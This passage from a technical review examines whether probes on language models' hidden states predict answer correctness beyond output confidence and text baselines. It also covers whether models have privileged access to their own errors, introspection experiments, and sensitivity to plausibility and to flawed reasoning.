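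On the first set of questions, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and gave the baseline six facts about each, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, so the hidden states added about 0.05, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero. When Kirin changed how the software split the questions into groups for testing, the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 versions.

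The baseline had some advantage because one of its six facts identified the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. Kirin included this fact because the hidden states also contained it.

Comparing two attempts at the same question is a better way to control for difficulty. Kirin had 73 pairs, from 43 questions, in which one attempt ended correctly and the other did not. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of the pairs (interval 64% to 83%). Confidence and the question's features did so in 52%, so difficulty can't explain the probe's result.

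However, a simple classifier that counted the words in the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the pairs. Both may have been detecting which attempt stated its answer sooner, which in most pairs was the wrong one. Across a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong attempt stated its answer sooner, but only 52% when it didn't. The signal was also too weak to confirm on grade-school maths (53% of 253 pairs) and on a closely related model (57% of 102 pairs).

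The same objection applies to CLUE's success at choosing among 64 solutions to one question, since a program that read the texts might have chosen equally well. Agreement between solutions can also indicate which answers to trust, without using hidden states. Once Kirin had four finished attempts at each question and could count how many agreed, the early probe did not measurably improve its decisions about which answers to trust. The probe's remaining advantage was that it was available after 48 tokens.

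### What is left after removing confidence

A researcher can also subtract the model's confidence and see what remains, instead of comparing a probe with it. Carmichael (2026) did this for single-token predictions in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. The quantity to predict was the model's *loss* on each token of Wikipedia text, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 if $p$ is 0.5, and about 4.6 if $p$ is 0.01.

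Carmichael ranked the tokens by probe score and by loss. He then removed from both rankings whatever he could predict from two controls, the probability of the model's favourite token and the length of the hidden-state vector. The correlation between the remainders is

$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \text{corr}(r_s - \hat r_s,\; r_\ell - \hat r_\ell)$$

where $r_s$ and $r_\ell$ are a token's ranks by probe score and by loss, and $\hat r_s$ and $\hat r_\ell$ are the ranks predicted from the controls. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of it. A stricter control, a small network trained on the final layer's hidden states, removed about half of what remained on GPT-2. So a middle layer held some information about the loss that this network could not recover from the last one.

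The remaining correlation varied unexpectedly between models. In Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data with nearly the same method, it was between 0.21 and 0.38 for most versions but only about 0.10 for those with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. One of these 24-layer models, with 1.4 billion parameters, reached 0.31 early in training, then lost most of that correlation while its predictions kept improving. In Llama 3.2, the correlation was 0.29 at 1 billion parameters and 0.09 at 3 billion, but in Qwen 2.5 it was 0.26 at 3 billion.

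The title attributes the signal to architecture, but the evidence also points to training. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden state size, yet they scored 0.31 and 0.09. Within Pythia, only one combination of layers and heads lost the signal, so we can't tell whether the layers or the heads mattered, or whether another model with that combination would lose it too. A probe that outperforms confidence on one model may therefore not do so on another of similar size and ability.

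Loss is calculated from the model's output probabilities, so confidence can predict it more easily than it can predict whether an answer is correct. The 60% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for maths or trivia. When Carmichael tested the probe on fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 on three models.

The claimed practical benefit is also small. When the probe and the confidence score each flagged 20% of GPT-2's tokens, 14.9% of the errors were flagged only by the probe. Replacing the probe with random flagging would have given 13.0%. On question answering, the corresponding figures for the probe were mostly between 11% and 13%, with no random baseline.

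### The baselines a probe has to beat

A probing result is hard to interpret without a baseline for question difficulty, and even a crude baseline can account for most of a probe's apparent success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a baseline that predicts whether an answer is correct from the question's category alone. The models' accuracy in three categories was 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%, so category is a good predictor of correctness. Using hidden states improved prediction accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline, which was less than the variation between test runs. Among the obscure questions, it reduced prediction accuracy by 2.5 points.

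Predicting correctness from the text alone tests a different explanation, that the wording of an answer reveals its errors. The test should use at least the answer's length and format. It should also include a classifier trained on the text, because in Kirin's results even one that used only word counts matched the probe on pairs of attempts. If the classifier is another language model, the comparison begins to test whether a model has special access to its own correctness.

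For answers such as YES and NO, the obvious baseline to compare with hidden states is the logit margin, the difference between the two answers' logits. Researchers should fit a cut-off for this margin before comparing accuracies. Longer answers have no single margin, but researchers can instead use token probabilities, the model's assessment of its own answer, or agreement between repeated samples.

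Beating these baselines one at a time is not enough, since they may be stronger together. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined five kinds of evidence: the answer itself, its format, its full text, the probabilities and repeated samples, and the prompt. They trained a classifier on each and a further classifier to combine their scores. They then added one more score, from a probe, and measured the change:

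$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(\text{output and hidden states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{output only})$$

The tests covered two tasks in cybersecurity. In one, the model had to give the catalogue code of a weakness or type of attack, and an answer was wrong if it contained a code that did not exist. The other used multiple-choice questions. The AUROCs were:

| Task and model | Output only | Hidden states only | Both |
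|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Codes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

The probes scored highest on codes, with an AUROC of 0.944, but the hidden states added least there, improving the combined prediction by only 0.002. On multiple choice, they improved it by 0.028 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama. The Llama gain would have been 0.060 if the baseline had used only the text of the chosen option, without the explanation the model wrote with it. Leaving out the probabilities and repeated samples also made the hidden states look more valuable, but it made the combined prediction worse.

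An output-only baseline can also exploit shortcuts, so a fair test has to deny the same shortcuts to both methods. A classifier given only the codes reached 0.983 for Qwen, but it could have memorised which codes were invented, because the same ones could appear in both the training and the test data. It might do much worse on codes it had never seen, and Li, Ma and Wang say they can't tell from their data how well either method would generalise.

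A probe can also save computation because it can use a single answer, while repeated sampling requires the model to answer the same question many times. A probe that only matched a baseline built on 20 samples would reveal nothing new about correctness, but it could still make 19 of those samples unnecessary.

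## Whether a model has special access to its own correctness

A probe can predict a model's correctness better than every output score without using anything specific to that model. For example, the hidden state at the end of a question may only encode that the question concerns an obscure footballer, a sign of difficulty that any capable model could detect. To test for *privileged access*, researchers check whether a model's hidden states predict its own success better than another model's hidden states do.

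This literature uses "introspection" for three abilities: an outside reader, such as a probe, decoding a model's states; a model describing its own states in words; and a model using an internal signal to change what it does, for example by revising a wrong answer. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, since a probe may decode a signal that the model never uses.

### What a reader can predict without the model

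Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. They passed each question through sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters and very little factual knowledge, and trained a small network on its output to make the prediction. The predictor used none of LLaMA's internals, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 across six datasets.

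The network could have learned which subjects LLaMA is bad at, or that two-option questions are easier to guess. It could also have learned flaws in the labels. One dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" gets no credit.

A probe on LLaMA's own hidden states did better than sBERT on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, scoring 0.888 against 0.826. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the probe fell to 0.703 and sBERT to 0.575. The probe's advantage was therefore larger on unfamiliar subjects, though it was much less accurate there. On those subjects, it also did slightly worse than the confidence in the model's output when it was told to answer in one word, which scored 0.731.

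Seo and colleagues use the probe's lead over sBERT to estimate self-awareness. This estimate is generous, because LLaMA may simply understand the questions better than sBERT, a much smaller encoder. For example, a model can recognise that a name is obscure from its knowledge of the world, without knowing anything about itself. A harder test is to compare the model with a second language model of similar ability.

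Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran such a test with fine-tuned language models instead of probes. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether Llama would get it right. Llama's predictions about itself were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were 78.2% accurate. This near-tie is weak evidence because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well. The results are more informative when the models were also given the answers. Qwen then predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly.

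The researchers then trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models. The input to this *generalized correctness model* is the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote the answer. On Qwen3-8B's answers it had an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own answers. On answers from Phi-3-mini, which was not one of the eight, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained only on Phi's answers. The general predictor was trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each specific one, which may explain its lead. But if models had a large advantage in judging their own answers, that advantage should have been harder to overcome by training on other models' answers.

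### Why agreement between models hides the effect

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can miss private information that really exists. They used three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K). To study one model, the target, they:

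1. recorded which questions the target answered correctly;
2. gave the question alone to the target and to the other models, and recorded each one's hidden states at the last token;
3. trained a linear probe on each model's hidden states, always to predict the *target's* correctness;
4. subtracted the AUROC of the best outside probe from that of the target's own probe.

They call the result the *premium gap*. A positive gap means the target's hidden states contain useful information that the other models' states lack. The outside readers also included an embedding model, which converts text to vectors but doesn't write answers.

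There was little or no gap on the full test sets. Outside probes matched the target's own probe for all three models in maths, and for all but Gemma on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may just represent questions better.

The problem with this test is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A probe that read Llama's hidden states and perfectly detected whether Llama would be right would therefore also be correct about Qwen on about 80 of 100 factual questions, without any information about Qwen. So a probe that reads only one model's private signal can appear to read another's.

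Ashuach and colleagues dealt with this by training the probes on all questions but testing them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If they had also trained only on those questions, an outside probe could have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

On these questions, the target's own probe beat the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. In maths it had no advantage. The researchers then repeated the test with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as an outside reader. The premium gaps on disagreements, averaged over layers, were:

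| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

The paper reports a factual advantage of about 5%, which appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, not a gain of 0.05 in AUROC. On TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe beat the best outside probe by 0.034 and closed 6.8% of that distance, which implies scores of about 0.53 and 0.50. The same arithmetic puts every model's own probe at roughly 0.5 to 0.6 on the factual disagreements, compared with about 0.75 on the full TriviaQA set. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging raises the largest gap to 0.081, but Gemma's own probe still reaches only about 0.56. The private signal is therefore detectable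 but too weak to use for checking answers.

Testing only on questions where one model is right and the other is wrong also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In the example above, a probe that perfectly predicts whether Llama is right would be wrong about Qwen on all 20 of these questions. The gap is therefore good evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but it overstates how much a checker would gain by reading them. Someone checking new answers has to handle the ordinary mix of questions, where the gap mostly disappears, and can't select the ones where the models differ without already knowing which answers are right.

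A plausible explanation for the split between facts and maths is that models differ in which facts they have memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem than on the model. The results by layer fit this explanation. On the factual tasks, the gap was close to zero in early layers and became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, where models are thought to retrieve facts. On MATH, it stayed around zero in all layers. On GSM1K, the outside probes did better in most layers, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of those problems.

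All these probes were applied after the model was given the question but before it had written anything, so they predict success rather than check an answer. A model may have no private sign at that point that it will solve a maths problem, but develop one while working through it. The best evidence on finished solutions comes from Piotrowski and colleagues, who found that Phi's maths solutions could be judged about as well from Llama's hidden states as from Phi's own. This also suggests that a model has little private advantage in judging its own maths.

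### What models report about themselves

Asking a model about itself is a different kind of test, because the model has to describe its state in words. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first's. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Ashuach and colleagues point out that this advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not consistently extend to unfamiliar tasks. The advantage was also in predicting behaviour rather than judging correctness, so a model could predict that it will answer "Chicago" without any sign that "Chicago" is wrong.

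Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal state directly and tested whether the model's report changed with it. To make a vector for a concept, such as writing in capitals, Lindsey took the model's activations on a text involving that concept and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", added the vector to the residual stream and asked whether the model detected one. When he used a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic models from 2025, reported an injection and named its concept about 20% of the time. They sometimes reported the injection in their opening words, before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

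Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported up to 53.9% of injections among its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 to 50 control trials without one. When Qwen named a wrong concept, the concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

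Even the correct names may not come from introspection. An injected vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model may say it without having identified anything. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right word much less often when the vector had been injected at later layers.

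The reports of detection are also less reliable than they seem. At many layers, models under injection were about as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought, which they had no way of knowing, as to say that they had received one themselves. At one of the better layers and the highest strength, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Reports of real injections were more common than either. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the gap between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself produced a similar drop.

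Even a model that could detect every injection might miss its own mistakes. An injection adds activity that the context gives no reason to expect, while an ordinary error can come from ordinary processing. A model that has learned a false fact can recall it in the same way as a true one, and Cheang and colleagues found this pattern in errors that come from strong associations.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, he put the unrelated word "bread" into Claude's reply, and Claude later described it as an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, Claude accepted it as intended. The word was just as inappropriate as before, but it now matched the preceding activations. This kind of check compares an output with what the model was about to write, so a wrong answer that the model chose itself would pass.

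### Using an internal signal to correct an answer

A model could also act on a sign of doubt without describing it. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, tests this with a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. A model that could tell which questions it would get wrong would pass exactly those to the teammate. The correlation between the models' choices and their earlier correctness was at most 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Visible cues, such as the length of a question, may account for part of that correlation.

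Correcting an answer requires more than checking it, because the model must also find a better one. A widely cited 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues is titled *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Piotrowski and colleagues got results consistent with that claim. When they told a model that all its solutions contained mistakes, its accuracy fell sharply.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for the signals behind successful corrections. They gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and then let it answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The 2024 paper concerned reasoning, whereas Gemma answered short factual questions with no written reasoning to revisit, so this result doesn't refute it. Gemma also missed most of its errors.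 It labeled 98% of its correct answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

Their explanation borrows a distinction from neuroscience. In a *first-order* system, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. In a *second-order* system, a partly separate process evaluates the answer once it is complete, much as a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The researchers looked for this evaluation in the hidden state at the line break after the answer. That token comes before the request to check the answer, so its hidden state can't depend on the request.

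A probe on this state predicted which errors Gemma would flag. Among wrong answers, its AUROC was 0.89 in one analysis and 0.96 in another, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of output signals, including Gemma's stated confidence. These scores measure how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was correct. For predicting correctness, the token probabilities (0.76) did slightly better than the stated confidence (0.74).

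More surprisingly, the probe could predict to some extent which revisions would fix a wrong answer. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the changes produced a correct one. In predicting which changes would do so, the probe had an AUROC of 0.614, while the output signals were no better than chance (0.475). On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.774 and the output signals 0.568. The probe still helped after the researchers controlled for an estimate of whether the model generally knows the answer, so its signal was not just a measure of that knowledge. However, they did not compare it with a probe on another model's hidden states, so the result doesn't show that the information is private to the model.

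The researchers intervened in Gemma's processing to test whether it uses the state at the line break. They measured error detection with $d'$, which is 0 when a model approves right and wrong answers equally often and increases as the model gets better at telling them apart.

- Scrambling the answer's tokens lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the original state at the line break, at layer 30, brought it back to 0.89.
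- Restoring either of two tokens between the line break and the end of the prompt did not help, even though probes could predict Gemma's verdict from them. Restoring the prompt's last token, just before Gemma gives its verdict, brought $d'$ to 1.25 at layer 35.
- Replacing the state at the line break with an average one had no effect on its own. It did make matters worse when the researchers also replaced the state of the answer's last token. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 with only the last answer token replaced and 0.31 with both.

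The line break therefore holds enough information to restore most of Gemma's error detection, but the last answer token holds much of the same information. The restored state may contain the answer as well as an evaluation of it, in which case later layers could be computing a new evaluation from the answer. Because these interventions measured only whether Gemma flagged its errors, the link between the signal and successful repair remains a correlation.

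## Whether the signal tracks logical validity

Kumaran and colleagues' probe predicted whether Gemma would approve an answer, not whether the answer was correct. A model may approve an argument because its conclusion follows from the premises, or only because the conclusion is familiar. Validity and familiarity mostly go together in ordinary text, so an internal score that responds only to familiarity can seem to measure validity. Telling which one a score tracks requires arguments deliberately written to separate them, some valid with unfamiliar conclusions and others invalid with familiar ones.

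### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

People often accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and psychologists have studied this *content effect* since the 1980s. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, 2025) looked for it in ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories, and counted a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the real world.

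The table shows a valid and an invalid argument for each of two conclusions, "some dogs are canines" and "some dogs are cats". All but the last example come from the paper. The figures show how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly on test syllogisms of each kind, both when it answered immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

| Kind | Example | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
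|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines. | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats. | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines. | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, implausible | No dogs are fish; no cats are fish; so some dogs are cats. | 98.0% | 100.0% |

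Both valid arguments have the form "all A are B; all A are C; so some C are B", which is valid for any categories as long as at least one A exists. The invalid arguments have only the premises that two categories each share no members with a third, so those two may or may not overlap.

When Qwen answered without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy on valid arguments was 39.1 points lower if the conclusion was implausible, and its accuracy on invalid arguments was 30.5 points lower if the conclusion was plausible. The paper measures the content effect as the average of these two drops, 34.8 points. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning, the content effect fell to under 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from about 21 points to less than 2.

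To see where the effect comes from, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a *steering vector* for validity at each layer. They averaged the hidden states just before the verdict over all the arguments that the model called valid, and subtracted the average over those that it called invalid:

$$v_{\text{validity}} = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{"valid"}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{"invalid"})$$

A plausibility vector was made in the same way, by showing the model each conclusion alone and asking whether it was true or false. Adding the validity vector to the hidden state pushes the model towards "valid", and subtracting it pushes towards "invalid". In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, pushing against the model's original verdicts reversed nearly all of them. The plausibility vector also reversed many verdicts about validity at some of these layers, and the validity vector reversed many judgements about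 truth.

The validity and plausibility vectors can substitute for each other because they point partly the same way. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models. At a similarity of 0.6, adding a plausibility vector of length 1 also moves the hidden state 0.6 along the validity direction. Vectors for two unrelated judgements (whether a request is harmless and which of two categories contains the other) had similarities of only −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity vector. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the validity and plausibility vectors were more similar.

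Some of the overlap between the "valid" and "true" vectors comes from the method. The vectors are computed from the model's own verdicts, so if a model tends to call plausible conclusions valid, its "valid" average will include more of them. The vectors may also share a general component of approval, since "valid" and "true" are both approving answers. The overlap doesn't by itself produce the content effect, the bias toward judging plausible conclusions valid. When models reasoned first, that bias nearly vanished, but the similarity between the vectors was not significantly lower.

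The researchers also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average hidden state on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to one layer while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, though they depended much less on plausibility. So removing plausibility from a validity signal doesn't guarantee that the remaining signal tracks logical validity.

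A probe might learn a direction that ignores plausibility if it were trained on true validity labels, with plausible and implausible conclusions equally common among valid and invalid arguments. The study does not test such a probe, but its results give a reason to distrust one trained on everyday arguments, where valid reasoning usually starts from true premises and ends in a believable conclusion.

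### Right answers from bad reasoning

In mathematics, a correct final answer can hide bad reasoning, much as a believable conclusion can. Most of the probes for written solutions were trained on labels that mark only whether the final answer is right. Such training doesn't teach a probe to score a circular solution lower than a sound one when both reach the right answer. This matters to anyone who will reuse the steps, such as a student or a mathematician building on a proof, but not to someone who only needs the number.

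Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, collected 1,001 flawed solutions to maths problems, all with the right final answer. They introduced four kinds of flaw:

- *Missing premise*: they deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on something the question no longer gives.
- *Missing reasoning*: they deleted an essential step from the solution.
- *Shuffled reasoning*: they put the steps in random order.
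- *Circular reasoning*: they had a language model write a solution that asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

One circular solution is for a problem about 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. It cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, gave the solution full marks and credited it with the equation $t + 2t = 60$, which appears nowhere in it.

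Nine large reasoning models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. But when a flawed solution ended in the right answer, they gave it full marks between 16.6% (Claude Fable 5) and 74.8% (o1) of the time. People had less trouble, but they worked on an easier subset. The 195 participants solved 80.8% of its problems and graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly.

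Sun and colleagues then examined the hidden states of four open models, which had the same weakness. They told each model to grade solutions strictly, recorded its hidden state at the last token of each solution, before it began grading, and sorted the solutions by its verdict. They trained a linear probe on sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. On new solutions of these two kinds, the probe for gpt-oss-20B distinguished sound from flawed with about 89% accuracy, but on flawed solutions that the model had accepted, the probe's accuracy was below 50%.

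Since all of these solutions have the right answer, the 89% can't come from telling right answers from wrong ones, but it could come from predicting the model's verdict. In the training cases, the verdict always agreed with the true label, so a probe that learned to predict the verdict would do as well as one that learned to recognise sound reasoning. The two would differ only on flawed solutions that the model accepted, which the verdict-predicting probe would misclassify as sound. The result fits this explanation, as does a later measurement. As gpt-oss-20B graded these solutions, the probes' estimated probability that they were sound rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.8.

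A verifier is most useful when the model accepts a flawed solution. If the model already rejects the solution, prompting it to check the solution is enough. A probe that misses every error the model misses adds nothing.

Training on all the cases, including the flawed solutions that the model accepted, gives a less bleak picture. For gpt-oss-20B, the new probe was still close to chance on the accepted flaws overall, but the average hides large differences between kinds of flaw. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions that each model and its probe caught:

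| Flaw | gpt-oss-20B: model | gpt-oss-20B: probe | Qwen3-4B: model | Qwen3-4B: probe | Qwen3-235B: model | Qwen3-235B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Missing premise | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 | 84.0 | 17.2 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 | 56.9 | 13.7 | 65.5 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

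The hidden states contain evidence of shuffling that the models' verdicts don't reflect, but it is doubtful that this is evidence about validity. One shuffled solution finds that Jake watched 6 hours of a show on Wednesday, then immediately gives the final answer for Friday, 19. A probe at the end of the text might detect that abrupt ending without tracking any of the steps. These percentages also count only flawed solutions, so a probe that raised many false alarms would still score well.

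Some of the dataset's "invalid" labels are also disputable. Rearranging true steps doesn't change what follows from the problem, and a solution that skips a subtraction may just be brief. The human graders were close to chance on missing steps. A missing premise is a clearer failure because it leaves the question with no determinate answer, and on those problems the probes were at most 5 points better than the models.

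The researchers also tested whether the right answer causes models to overlook flaws. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted, raised the final answer by 1, recorded the hidden states at the changed answer and inserted them into a run on the original text. Depending on the model, 52 to 86% of the verdicts changed from "correct" to "incorrect". The answer clearly affects the verdict, but changing it also introduces a real mistake. In one example, gpt-oss-20B rejected a circular solution because a coefficient was wrong, but still described the explanation leading up to the change as verbose at worst. A reversed verdict therefore doesn't show that the model has detected the original flaw.

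### Recognising where a problem came from

Hidden states also record a great deal about a problem's format. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks from each of three datasets, which stood for three types of reasoning:

- LogiQA 2.0 stood for *deduction*, drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are.
- ARC-Challenge stood for *induction*, generalising from observed patterns.
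- αNLI stood for *abduction*, choosing the best explanation for some observations.

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified with 100% accuracy whether a task called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. Each type of task came from a different dataset, so the probe might only have recognised the dataset. To test this, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the hidden states from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. They subtracted the predictions and retrained the probe on what remained. Its accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

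This fall was close to inevitable because each dataset represents a different type of reasoning, so removing the differences between datasets also removes the differences between types of reasoning. If one number in the hidden state averages 2 for LogiQA, 5 for ARC and 9 for αNLI, the regression subtracts roughly those averages, leaving each dataset with an average near zero. That would happen whether the differences came from punctuation or from three distinct ways of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this and suggest that future work remove only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

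The experiment shows that the original 100% was no evidence that the hidden states contain information about types of reasoning, though they may still contain it. The probe remained nearly perfect when comparing only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, so vocabulary and subject matter were probably enough to tell the tasks apart. In a further test, the paper reports that the number of options alone classifies 33.3% of the tasks correctly, which is hard to make sense of. Only αNLI has two options, so the figure should be two-thirds.

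The researchers also tried to change the model's type of reasoning by steering its hidden states from one type towards another. This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for steering in random directions. The test had at most 15 tasks, so this difference is weak evidence either way.

None of this measures validity, since valid and invalid arguments can both be deductive. But the same confusion can arise whenever valid and invalid examples come from different sources, as in Noël's main test, where people wrote the valid proofs and language models wrote the invalid ones. Subtracting the effect of the source afterwards would also remove any real signal, so the examples have to share a source from the start.

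### When a solution becomes unrecoverable

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, avoided mixing sources by having each model generate all of its own examples. They used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and collected 144,000 *traces* (written attempts) from each on the same 35,854 hard maths problems. They tested whether probes could show both that an attempt had failed and how.

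To find out how each wrong trace failed, they used *rollouts*. They cut the trace into steps of at least 400 tokens, kept the text up to a chosen step and had the model continue from there, usually 8 or 16 times. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the value of that position. If 3 of 8 succeed, the estimate is 0.375.

A low value at one step may be temporary, because the model can notice a mistake later. The researchers therefore took the best value at the current step or any later one:

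$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

where $V_t$ is the value after step $t$, and step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. They called a position unrecoverable once $V_t^*$ was 0.1 or less, and divided the wrong traces into three types:

- A *capability gap* is unrecoverable from the start, so the model almost never solves the problem from any point in the trace.
- A *near miss* stays recoverable to the end. Another attempt from its last recorded step could still succeed.
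- A *PIT*, the paper's label, starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable at a particular step, the PIT step.

Suppose the values at steps 0 to 4 are 0.5, 0, 0.375, 0 and 0. The best reachable values are then 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0, so this trace is a PIT and its PIT step is step 3. Step 1 is not the PIT step, because the value rises to 0.375 at step 2.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a small transformer on the hidden states to predict whether the final answer was correct. Its AUROC on new problems was 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. They had decided in advance that a lead below 0.05 would not count, so the transformer's lead was too small. But adding the transformer's score to the text features raised their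 AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the hidden states contained some information that these features lacked.

The probe missed some types of failure much more than others. The table counts a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct:

| Type of failure | Share of the 8B model's wrong traces | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
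| PIT | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

These rates are high partly because about 83% of the 8B model's traces were correct. With a base rate that high, a well-calibrated probe's estimate drops below 50% only when there is strong evidence that a trace is incorrect.

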